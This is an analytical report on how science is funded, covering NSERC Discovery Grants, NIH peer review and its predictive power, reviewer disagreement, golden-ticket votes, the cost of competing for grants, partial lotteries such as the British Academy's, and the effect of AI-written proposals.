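A programme that funds 63 per cent of applicants cannot gain much from choosing among them, because it rejects so few. With the lognormal spread of productivity assumed earlier and a signal that has a 0.2 correlation with productivity, the funded group would be about 15 per cent more productive than all applicants if the 90/10 ratio is 29, and about 7 per cent more productive if it is 5. Selection is therefore worthwhile only if it uses up less than about 13 per cent of the money's value in the first case, or 7 per cent in the second. Gordon and Poulin's figure is above both limits, Roorda's is below both, and the C$14,000 figure is between the two limits. The case for selection would be stronger with a better signal and weaker if funding has diminishing returns.

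### Equal shares and their limits

Vaesen and Katzav tested the usual objection to equal funding, that nobody would have enough, in *How much would each researcher receive...?* (2017). They calculated what each qualified researcher would get if governments divided equally the money they now award by competition. BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, reports the results as about $600,000 per researcher every five years in the United States and 500,000 in the Netherlands. Vaesen and Katzav estimate that this is enough on average to keep junior staff at current levels, but a laboratory of fifteen people would have to shrink, while a professor with no staff could hire some.

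The size of an equal share also depends heavily on who counts as a researcher and which money is divided. *A Radical Proposal for Funding Science* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, would divide about $120 billion of US federal science spending among about 250,000 university faculty. Each would get $480,000 a year, four times the American figure that BIEN reports.

Canada's own numbers imply much smaller grants. If NSERC had shared its 2025 Discovery money equally among everyone who applied, each would have received about C$29,600 a year, slightly less than the smallest award it made. Some research could easily continue on that amount. But below some **minimum viable scale**, a grant cannot pay for a student or keep an instrument running, so a funder that makes its grants too small may get little from any of them. Fortin and Currie's possible threshold of C$16,000 to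 C$25,000 is not far below C$29,600, and prices have risen since the early 2000s.

**Entry by weak applicants** would push the share lower. A near-certain grant would attract professors who do not apply now, some of them because they have no promising project. If 1,000 more professors applied each year, the equal share would drop to about C$22,800. A stricter eligibility test would keep some of them out, but the stricter the test, the more it would resemble the review that blanket funding is supposed to replace. NSERC already offers C$22,000 a year for two years to some researchers at small universities who fall just below its funding line, provided that the university adds its own support. It made 47 such offers in 2025.

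**Expensive fields** are harder to fit into a scheme of equal grants, because C$30,000 may be ample for a number theorist but far too little for someone building a particle detector. NSERC therefore funds the largest costs separately. Subatomic physics has its own budget and reviewers, and NSERC (2026) had C$9.7 million available that year for 58 applications requesting C$15.3 million. Research equipment also has a separate competition, in which only 27 per cent of applicants succeeded in 2025. Canada can spread its Discovery Grants so widely partly because it pays for much of the expensive equipment through separate, more selective programmes.

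## Choosing by peer review at the US National Institutes of Health

Most applicants for a Canadian Discovery Grant succeed, but most applicants for the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, are rejected. The NIH's choices therefore depend much more on how well reviewers can predict which research will be good. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) lists 42,022 applications for R01s and equivalent grants in 2025 and 5,471 awards, a success rate of 13.0 per cent. The average award was $664,005.

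### From application to award

When a cell biologist applies for an R01, NIH sends her proposal to a committee of outside scientists called a study section, and at least three members write critiques. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which covers applications due since 25 January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility, each from 1 (best) to 9. They no longer score the applicant or her university, and only judge whether they have the expertise and resources the project needs. NIH made the change partly to stop a scientist's general reputation from swaying reviewers.

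Each of the three reviewers also gives a preliminary score for overall impact, meaning how likely the project is to change its field. Reviewers judge this separately and do not average their other scores, but Patterson (2025), in *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, tells researchers at Florida State University that the overall score cannot be better than the score for importance.

The study section normally discusses the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores. After the discussion, the three reviewers announce their final scores and every member votes privately. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute (NIAID), NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 2.34 becomes a score of 23. An R01 application also gets a percentile, which ranks it against others that the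 same study section has recently reviewed. Lower scores and percentiles are better, so an application at the 5th percentile did better than about 95 per cent of the others.

The proposal then goes to one of NIH's institutes, where staff recommend which proposals to fund, an advisory council gives a second review and the director decides. In a webinar, NIH (2026) said that about half its institutes had historically used a "payline", its name for a funding line. With a payline at the 10th percentile, a proposal at the 9th would normally be funded and one at the 11th would not.

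NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026. The institutes must still consider the reviews, but they also weigh their own priorities, the applicant's career stage and existing NIH funding, and the geographic spread of grants. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes hiding the final score and percentile from applicants and institute staff, who would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25 per cent), "competitive" (the next 25 per cent) or not discussed. AIBS (2026), an association of biologists, opposed the plan in comments to the agency.

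Study sections have also discussed fewer applications since a lapse in federal funding in October 2025 made them miss many meetings. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the share of applications discussed at 30 to 35 per cent for most meetings in the round that ends in January 2027. Applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still receive funding.

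Some awards then face another check. In WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026), Jennifer Troyer, a former official at NIH's genome institute, says awards she had signed were stopped because the health department, the White House or its budget office objected.

Grants have also become harder to win. Berg (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, shows that the success rate for research project grants fell from above 30 per cent to about 20 per cent soon after Congress finished doubling NIH's budget in 2003, and then stayed near that level through 2024. For R01s and equivalents, the rate dropped from 18.7 per cent in 2024 to 13.0 per cent in 2025. The rise in applications alone would have lowered it to 16.7 per cent. The rest came from a fall in awards, from 7,000 to 5,471, which NIH attributes partly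 to paying for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, claims that the percentile down to which NIH funds nearly every application has tightened from about the 9th to the 4th.

### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the work. The relationship held after controlling for each scientist's past publications, past grants and institution, so reviewers seem to have seen something in the proposals that a CV did not show.

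Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within this group, scores did little to distinguish the more productive grants from the less productive ones. The two papers' findings can be reconciled, because a sample of 130,000 grants is large enough to detect a small average difference, even one that is of little help in choosing between two strong proposals.

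Lauer and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 grants that NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded over thirty years. They tested how well a grant's peer-review percentile predicted whether it would produce a paper in the most-cited tenth. Their measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen grant that produced such a paper had a better percentile than a randomly chosen grant that did not, so 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is a coin toss. The result was 0.52, according to Wang (2026) in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*.

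All of these studies looked only at funded grants, because nobody can observe the results of a project that never took place. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that this makes them invalid as tests of whether scores predict citations. The funding line removes most of the poorly scored proposals, so the analyst sees only a narrow range of scores. Suppose that scores and results both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *ρ* among all applicants. If a funder pays for the best-scored fifth, the standard deviation of scores among winners is about 0.47 times that among all applicants. Calling this ratio *u*, the correlation among the winners is

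*ρ*ᵥᵥ = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²).

With *ρ* at 0.4, the correlation among winners is only 0.2.

Running the formula backwards gives rough estimates of the correlations implied by the published figures. If citations vary as much between grants as Bertolotti and colleagues found they do between professors, Li and Agha's 15 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 among funded grants and 0.2 among all applicants. The heart institute's 0.52 corresponds to about 0.04 among funded grants and less than 0.1 among all applicants. The narrow range therefore makes the scores look less predictive than they are, but the heart institute's percentiles remain a poor predictor even after correcting for it.

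Exceptions to the ranking create another bias. Staff who fund a proposal with a poor score usually have a reason, such as an unusual method that they think will work. If their reasons are good, the poorly scored grants in the data will be better than poorly scored proposals in general, and the scores will look less useful than they are. Institutes also often renegotiate projects after review, so the funded work may differ from what the reviewers scored. Citations are a noisy measure of output, which weakens the correlation, but reviewers may like the kind of work that their colleagues like to cite, which would strengthen it.

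Other studies are mixed but mostly discouraging. Gallo and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among 227 funded biology projects. Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and concluded that peer review of grants was at best a weak predictor of later performance. Its clearest documented effect was a bias against innovative work.

### Whether reviewers agree

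A score cannot predict much if different reviewers would have given a different one. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, collected ratings and critiques of 25 applications from 43 reviewers. The reviewers did not agree on the quality of the applications. They also did not agree on how to turn strengths and weaknesses into a number, so two reviewers who found the same faults could still give different scores.

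This result also comes from applications with a narrow range of quality, because NIH had eventually funded all 25. Erosheva and colleagues (2021) showed that measured agreement can fall to about zero when analysts keep only the best-rated applications, even though the same reviewers agree moderately across the full range. Pier and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence that reviewers cannot rank strong proposals consistently, but much weaker evidence that they cannot tell strong proposals from poor ones.

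Graves and colleagues (2011) had reviewers' scores for all 2,705 applications in an Australian funding competition. They repeatedly drew new samples from these scores, as if the funder had picked different reviewers, and worked out which applications would have won each time. Of the 620 applications that had won, 59 per cent lost in some of the draws. Only 9 per cent of all applications, or about 240, won in every draw. The 59 per cent includes applications that rarely lost as well as those that lost half the time, so it is not the share of awards decided by chance.

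Averaging several scores reduces the noise. If the scores of two independent reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *R* is the correlation expected between that average and the average of another *n* reviewers. With *r* at 0.2, three reviewers give 0.43 and ten give 0.71. But twenty votes in a study section are not twenty independent opinions, because most members vote after hearing the scores of the three who wrote critiques.

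Discussion does not reliably solve the problem. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two panels score the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In an experiment with NIH-style panels, Pier and colleagues (2017) found that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. A panel can therefore become much more confident in its ranking without the ranking becoming more reliable. Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often out of funding range than into it.

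### What winning a grant changes

Economists estimate a grant's effect by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Comparing all winners with all losers would not isolate that effect, because the winners probably had better proposals to begin with. If the funding line is at the 20th percentile, researchers at the 19th and the 21st are likely to be very similar, and noise in the scores largely determines who gets the money, which makes the comparison convincing.

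Funders sometimes give grants to applicants below the line and reject others above it, so the calculation has to allow for this. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants just above the line get grants and 20 per cent of those just below it do. If the first group publishes 0.6 more papers on average than the second, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6 / (0.8 − 0.2), or one extra paper.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, applied this approach to R01 applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggest that the effect is small because many unsuccessful applicants find other funding. If so, the estimate compares researchers who have an R01 with researchers who often have another grant, and does not show that $1.7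 million buys only one paper. It also applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff, and a grant might have a larger effect for an outstanding proposal.

The effect on one applicant may also differ from the effect on science, because if a rejected applicant wins a foundation grant instead, someone else goes without that grant. Azoulay and Li cite much more favourable estimates for NIH funding overall. More than 40 per cent of grants produce research that a private company's patent cites, and each dollar yields about two dollars of value in the private sector. These estimates are compatible with Jacob and Lefgren's, because spending more on research could be very valuable even if it made little difference which of two similar applicants received the money.

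Later studies found larger effects where applicants had fewer alternatives or were at an earlier stage. Azoulay and Li report that, in Howell's (2017) study of small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy, an early award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared young Dutch scientists just above and just below a funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, partly because some of the losers stopped applying.

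Yang Wang, Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who had narrowly won an R01 with those who had narrowly missed one. A near miss made a scientist more likely to disappear permanently from the NIH system, but those who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners did. Weaker scientists may have been more likely to leave, but the researchers concluded that this could not explain the whole difference.

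A separate comparison tests the position of the funding line. When stimulus money briefly let the heart institute fund more grants, it supported 165 R01s that had missed the line, alongside 458 that had met it. Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference between the groups in citation impact per million dollars. But the extra grants were smaller and shorter, and small grants often look better per dollar because returns diminish as grants grow. Nora Volkow, who directs NIH's drug abuse institute, said in the NIH webinar that her institute had made a similar comparison and also found no differences, but she gave no figures.

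### Golden tickets

If the average score is a poor guide near the funding line, a funder might let individual reviewers overrule it. A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes such a vote since 2017, and the NSF proposes trials in its budget request for 2027. Supporters argue that averaging favours proposals nobody objects to over those that one reviewer recognises as exceptional. Many proposals would be candidates, since 53 of 239 unfunded proposals in Swiss data that Wang examined had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line.

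Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it turns down. Because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere, Wang could track what happened to these papers afterward, while studies of funded grants cannot track unsuccessful applications.

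Suppose one rejected paper has scores of 5, 5 and 5 and another has 8, 4 and 3. Both average 5, but only the second has a single enthusiastic reviewer. Wang's "minority-support" rule identifies such papers by the gap between their two highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. Wang used this rule and several others to fill the same number of extra places each, equal to 10 per cent of the papers the conference had accepted each year. Wang then measured each paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions after two years, and compared the results with those of a lottery among all the rejected papers.

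| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer's unusual enthusiasm | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Ranking by average score beat ranking by one reviewer's enthusiasm by 7.75 percentile points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Ranking by the highest single score also did well, but mainly because a paper with a very high score tends to have a good average. Once Wang removed the part explained by the average, the highest score had no clear advantage. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average, in which only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated bar for acceptance. Their citations differed by just 0.17 percentile points.

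On this evidence, a funder with money for a few extra grants would do better to fund the next proposals in the ranking than to hand out golden tickets. The result is also relevant to NIH's argument against paylines. Jon Lorsch, an NIH deputy director, pointed out in the NIH webinar that a proposal with scores of 3, 3 and 3 and one with 1, 3 and 6 could both get a final score of 30. Staff who read the critiques may have good reasons to prefer the second proposal, but Wang's results suggest that its single score of 1 is not a good reason.

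Unlike a conference paper, which reports finished work, a grant proposal describes work that may fail, so reviewers may disagree about it because some are more willing to accept the risk. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied ARPA-E, where programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, and short-term performance did not clearly suffer.

A real golden ticket is also scarce. A reviewer who has only one may save it for a proposal she knows a great deal about. Conference reviewers can give as many high scores as they like, so a high score may just come from someone who scores everything generously. Wang could not correct for this because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for every paper.

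Citations are an especially poor proxy here because golden tickets are meant to find the rare project that changes a field, and a rule could find more of those while doing no better on average. Two years is also too short to detect a paper whose importance emerges in its twentieth year. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8 per cent of the rejected papers, and the missing ones may include some that a lone supporter was right about. Wang's test is evidence against treating one high score as a sign of hidden quality, but a funder would have to track projects funded by real golden tickets to learn whether reviewers use them well.

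### Where the ranking fails

A correlation of 0.2 would be useful to a funder even under the narrower spread of productivity considered earlier. If the correlation is below 0.1, as the heart institute's grants suggest, the gain from choosing the top tenth of applicants is at most about half as large.

Reviewers are much more useful for making broad distinctions than for ranking strong proposals. About 240 of the Australian applications won no matter which reviewers' scores the analysts drew, and average scores helped Wang find better papers even among those the conference had rejected. Among grants in NIH's top fifth, however, scores predicted little, and the heart institute's grants just below the line did about as well per dollar as those above it.

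With a success rate of 13 per cent, NIH has to choose among the top proposals, where scores are least informative. A panel may be able to identify the best quarter of proposals fairly well, but NIH can afford to fund only about half that many. If it adopts the proposed categories, about 10,500 of 42,022 applications would be "most competitive", nearly twice the 5,471 awards it made in 2025. Staff would then have to reject almost half of that group without seeing its scores. They might lose little useful information, but there is no good evidence that their choices would be better than ranking by score. Without paylines, researchers will also find it harder to measure what a grant achieves, because comparing applicants on either side of a payline has been among the best ways to do so.

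## The cost of competing for grants, and partial lotteries

NIH turned down about 36,500 applications for R01s and equivalent grants in 2025. If reviewers cannot reliably rank the strong proposals, much of the time spent writing and judging them may do very little to improve the funder's choices.

### Why applicants work so hard on proposals

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant competition as a contest that researchers pay to enter with their time. Each researcher has one idea, with scientific value *v*. The funder cannot see *v* and ranks proposals by their strength, *x*. A stronger proposal takes more work, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. Proposals are informative because of this difference, since a researcher with a poor idea would have to work too hard to match one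 with a good idea. Each researcher picks the *x* that maximises

(*v*₀ + *v*) *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) *c*(*v*, *x*).

Here *η*(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins, and *c* is the value of the research she gives up to write it. She recovers a share *k* of that loss because writing sharpens her ideas. *v*₀ is the value to her of any promotion or prestige that winning brings.

Suppose reviewers judge perfectly, *v*₀ is zero, and the funder can pay for one researcher in ten. The researchers with the top tenth of ideas all write proposals just strong enough that nobody outside that group would bother to match them. For the researcher exactly at the funding line, the unrecovered effort of writing is worth as much as her project. If the funder cuts the number of grants, the line rises and everyone still above it has to write a stronger proposal. When only one of many researchers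 can win, the winner's closest rival has an idea almost as good as hers, so staying ahead takes unrecovered effort worth nearly as much as her project.

A simpler version is easier to put numbers on. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, supposes that *n* identical applicants compete for a grant worth *v*, and that each one's chance of winning is their share of everyone's effort. If effort costs *c* per unit and the others put in *X* between them, an applicant who puts in *x* can expect to gain

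*vx* / (*x* + *X*) − *cx*.

When everyone chooses the best *x*, each applicant spends *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*² on applying, and together they spend *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The table illustrates this for a grant worth $100,000.

| | 50% success rate | 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per grant | 2 | 10 |
| Cost to each applicant | $25,000 | $9,000 |
| Total cost of applying | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Value of the grant | $100,000 | $100,000 |

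Each applicant does less work when the odds are worse, but there are so many more applicants that their total work rises from half the value of the grant to nine-tenths of it.

Since these applicants are identical, the funder could choose among them at random and lose nothing. In Gross and Bergstrom's model applicants differ, so competition does at least select better projects. In their main numerical example, good ideas are rare and researchers recover a third of the effort they put into writing proposals. If the best possible idea is worth 100 and reviewers judge perfectly, a funder that supports half of all researchers gets projects worth 65 on average, but each grant also accounts for 35 in lost research. If it supports a tenth, the average project is worth 84 but the lost research rises to 69. The net gain to science per grant therefore falls by about half, from 30 to 15. Gross and Bergstrom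 did not take these parameters from data, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

The prestige of winning a grant increases the wasted effort. A researcher who needs a grant to get tenure will work harder on her proposal, but her rivals will too, so the same projects win. If these career benefits (*v*₀) are large and grants are few, science can lose more from the competition than it gains from the funded research. The funder would then do better to divide the money equally, as in blanket funding, or to award grants at random.

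Unreliable reviewing reduces the effort wasted on proposals, because a scientist who knows that panels can't tell a very good proposal from an excellent one has little reason to keep improving hers. Gross and Bergstrom therefore worry that when funders advertise their choices as purely meritocratic, applicants will underestimate the role of luck and put in too much work.

If effort depends on the value of the grant and the number of rivals, shorter application forms should not save much time. Two cases fit this prediction. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its form in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals, individually and in total. Two NSF divisions introduced a short preliminary proposal in 2012, but applicants' total workload barely fell and the NSF later abandoned the scheme. Gross and Bergstrom call these anecdotes, and other things may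 have changed at the same time.

### What applications cost in practice

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in several disciplines that estimate a single proposal takes 25 to 50 days of work. At success rates of 10 to 25 per cent, that comes to 100 to 500 days for each funded project. An evaluation of Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, estimated that grant writing cost the equivalent of 30 to 50 per cent of the programme's funding.

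Most estimates of the time spent on grant proposals rely on researchers' own reports, which may be inaccurate. As a rough check, one study found that American academics spent an average of 4.6 hours a week on grant writing, or about 28 eight-hour days over a 48-week year. This is consistent with estimates of 25 to 50 days per proposal if the average academic writes about one a year, but not if they write three, since each would then take less than ten days.

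Reviewing grant applications costs much less than preparing them. An Australian study attributed 85 per cent of the total cost to applicants, 10 per cent to reviewers and panels, and 5 per cent to administration. Reviewing can still take a lot of time, and one evaluation of British research council funding put it at 192 person-years.

Small prizes with many applicants can cost more than they pay out once the applicants' time is counted, which the funder's accounts don't do. *Funding schemes that cost more than they award* (Barnett, 2025) describes an Australian social science fellowship worth A$25,000. It had 100 applicants in one year and 160 the next, with one winner each year. Each applicant had to write two pages and record a five-minute video. Barnett assumes this took two days, which makes the applicants' time worth A$35,000 in the first year and A$56,000 in the second, even at the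 minimum wage. If it took only one day, the 160 applicants' time would still be worth more than the award.

### Whether the effort is wasted

Writing a proposal can also be useful. A biologist may discover while planning an experiment that it needs another control group, and she can use what she learned whether or not she wins the grant. In a 2018 survey that Myers cites, American scientists said that about 38 per cent of their time on federal proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Subtracting that share would reduce the waste in the illustration with ten applicants from $90,000 to about $56,000.

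Myers also looked at whether fundraising takes time away from research, using 2,640 professors from the national survey described earlier. The professors forecast how they would spend their time over the next five years. Among those who expected similar funding, professors who planned 10 per cent more teaching, administration and other work planned almost 3 per cent less research. Those who planned 10 per cent more fundraising planned about the same amount of research as everyone else.

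This result is somewhat surprising, because fundraising and research take hours out of the same week. Myers suggests that fundraising improves projects and so makes researchers want to spend more time on them. But a professor with an exciting idea may plan to do more fundraising and more research. An attempt to correct for this gave estimates too imprecise to rule out a modest loss of research time. The answers are also forecasts, which nobody has checked against what the professors did.

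Applicants who lose may benefit too. Myers cites several studies, including one by Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), as evidence that scientists who apply for grants publish much more than those who do not, and tend to publish on the ideas in their applications whether or not they win. Preparing a proposal may have helped them start the project. But more active scientists may also apply more often, and Myers acknowledges that selection could explain the pattern. Schweiger and colleagues report a less encouraging study, in which resubmitted proposals were less likely to win than new ones, so reviewers' feedback does not seem to have helped much.

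In Myers's model, a competition is better than a lottery if an hour of proposal writing creates more value for society than the applicant loses by spending it. That could easily be true, since scientists collect only a tiny part of the value of their work, but it could just as easily be true of an hour in the laboratory. It is more useful to compare the social value of proposal writing with that of whatever the applicant would otherwise have done. If she would have done research, society may lose more than she does.

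### How a partial lottery changes the incentive

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, and grants go to proposals drawn at random from that group. Let *q* be the share of researchers who qualify for the draw and *p* the share who receive a grant. A researcher who qualifies has a *p*/*q* chance of winning, so qualifying is worth *p*/*q* times as much to her as a guaranteed grant.

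If half of all researchers qualify for a lottery and a tenth win, each qualifier has a one in five chance of a grant. She will do a fifth of the work she would have done if everyone who met the same bar were funded. There are five qualifiers for each grant, so the total work per grant is the same as in an ordinary competition that funds half of all researchers. In Gross and Bergstrom's example with perfect review, the lottery lowers the work per grant from 69 to 35 and the average value of a funded project from 84 to 65, so the work saved is greater than the value lost.

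A partial lottery reduces the effort researchers spend competing only if the bar for entry is low enough. If 12 per cent of researchers qualify for the lottery and 10 per cent win grants, they will compete almost as hard to qualify as they would have for the grants. Gross and Bergstrom expect that the most efficient bar would remove poor projects without trying to rank good ones.

Their model keeps the number of potential applicants fixed, but a lottery might attract people who would not have entered a conventional competition. The time these people spend applying would offset some of the savings.

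### What funders have tried

About a dozen funders had used partial lotteries by early 2025, and they leave different amounts to chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, one of the first, has used a draw for its Explorer Grants since the 2010s. Its reviewers sort proposals into fundable and not fundable, and every fundable proposal has the same chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation ranks proposals as usual and draws lots only when several are tied at the funding line. The Swiss method is fairer than inventing a reason to prefer one tied proposal over another, but it probably saves applicants little work, because they can still avoid the draw by writing a slightly better proposal.

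The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has published the most detailed results. It began drawing lots in 2022 for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 over two years. Ken Emond, its head of research awards, said in a webinar reported by Schulz (2024) that most applications deserved funding and that assessors had spent a lot of time making "very fine distinctions" between them. About 60 per cent of applicants now pass the quality test and enter the draw. At the time, 27 per cent of all applicants got a grant, so those in the draw had about a 45 per cent chance.

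The effect on the total work of applying and assessing is uncertain. Assessors no longer have to make the fine distinctions, and Emond said that feedback is easier because the Academy can tell unsuccessful applicants whether they failed the quality test or lost the draw. But the number of applicants has risen by about 70 per cent, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Unless the average time per application has fallen by more than 41 per cent, applicants as a group are spending more time than before.

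The lottery seems to have caused much of this increase. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...?* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships before and after the change, and found about 500 additional applicants a year. Emond thinks many of them had previously ruled themselves out.

**Diversity** has increased, mainly because different people apply. Asian and British Asian researchers' share of applications rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards from 11 to 17 per cent. Had their success rate relative to other applicants stayed the same, the rise in applications would have brought their share of awards to about 16 per cent. The draw is random, so the remaining gap between 19 and 17 per cent comes from the quality test or from chance. The mix of institutions changed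 less. Awards to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London and to independent scholars rose from 85 to 87 per cent of the total.

Surveys of applicants in New Zealand (Liu and colleagues, 2020) and scientists in Germany (Philipps, 2022) found opinion divided on lotteries, though respondents preferred partial lotteries to full ones. The Academy's chief executive says rejected applicants have become more accepting of the outcome, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). This is plausible, since losing a draw is not a judgement on an applicant's work, but it is the funder's impression of its own scheme.

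There is much less evidence about research results. The Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because grants last up to two years, which made three years too short to see what recipients produced. Emond said that many winners later obtained much larger grants, but without a comparison with the losers, this is weak evidence about the lottery.

Qualified applicants who win the draw differ only by chance from those who lose, so the difference in their later work is a good estimate of a grant's effect. To find out whether a panel would choose better projects than the lottery, the Academy would also need assessors to rank the qualified proposals, while still awarding the grants by lottery. Ranking them all would bring back much of the work the Academy wanted to save, though ranking a sample might be enough.

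### The case against lotteries

Critics object that a lottery discards information. How much this matters depends on how informative the scores are. In the earlier example with a signal of 0.2 and a 90/10 ratio of 29, the top-scoring tenth of applicants are 1.54 times as productive as the average applicant. If the funder instead draws the same number at random from the top-scoring half, they are 1.21 times as productive, a loss of 22 per cent. With a 90/10 ratio of 5, the loss is about 11 per cent.

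The lottery would therefore have to save time worth roughly a tenth to a fifth of the grants. That seems possible if the Horizon 2020 estimate is right and applicants spend much less time on applications under a lottery, but there is little evidence that they do. Drawing from the top quarter instead of the top half would reduce the loss to about 12 per cent under the wide spread and preserve more of the incentive to compete. The loss would also be smaller if scores are less informative among strong proposals than among proposals in general, as the NIH evidence suggests.

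Some funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund, give grants directly to proposals that reviewers find outstanding and draw lots among the merely good ones. This uses the judgments that reviewers are most confident about. But because an outstanding proposal still guarantees a grant, ambitious applicants have a reason to keep polishing theirs.

Critics also expect applicants to submit weaker proposals once they need only pass a threshold. At the British Academy, the share of proposals that pass has stayed at around 60 per cent in every round since the lottery began. This counts slightly against the worry, although assessors may have become more lenient.

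The effect of lotteries on public trust is harder to assess. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for expert panels that leave the final decision to chance, and scientists may take reviewing less seriously if their reviews matter less. Gross and Bergstrom concede that lotteries may be politically untenable. A funder can reply that chance already decides many close cases, but it may lose support by admitting this.

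### AI-written applications

Language models make proposals easier to write, but the contest model suggests that this will not reduce wasted effort. In Myers's formula, applicants spend a total of *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which does not depend on the cost per unit of effort, *c*. If writing becomes twice as easy for everyone, applicants produce proposals twice as strong and give up as much research as before.

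AI could also make proposals less informative. A well-written proposal is evidence of a good idea only if good ideas are easier to write up well. If a model can quickly produce a fluent, well-organised proposal for any idea, reviewers learn less from fluency and organisation. They may still learn something from the idea itself if they have time to think about it.

The best evidence so far comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which uses confidential NIH and NSF proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities. It uses the frequency of words that language models use unusually often to estimate how much of each abstract a model had written or altered, then compares proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, high AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than low use, which is a large difference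 when overall R01 success rates are below 20 per cent. At the NSF, there was no clear relationship.

Proposals with more AI involvement were also closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Qian and colleagues checked whether writing style explained this by having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting hardly changed the similarity measure, so the ideas seem to have become more conventional. That is worrying if reviewers already tend to filter out novel work.

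It is unclear whether AI helps worse projects win NIH grants. Grants with high AI use in their proposals produced about 5 per cent more papers in their first year or two, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. The extra papers could mean that AI helped researchers explain good projects, or only that people who use AI for proposals also use it to write papers faster. The comparisons are also correlational, and researchers might use AI more on the proposals they care about most.

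NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025 the agency has accepted no more than six applications per investigator per calendar year, and it does not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas. The limit stops extreme cases, but NIH expects it to affect relatively few investigators, so it will not reduce the total number of applications much.

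The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which fund early-career researchers, rose from 4,807 in the 2026 call to 7,710 in the 2027 call. The council expects to fund about one in twenty. If each proposal still takes 25 to 50 working days, applicants will together spend 500 to 1,000 working days, or roughly two to five years, for each five-year grant awarded.

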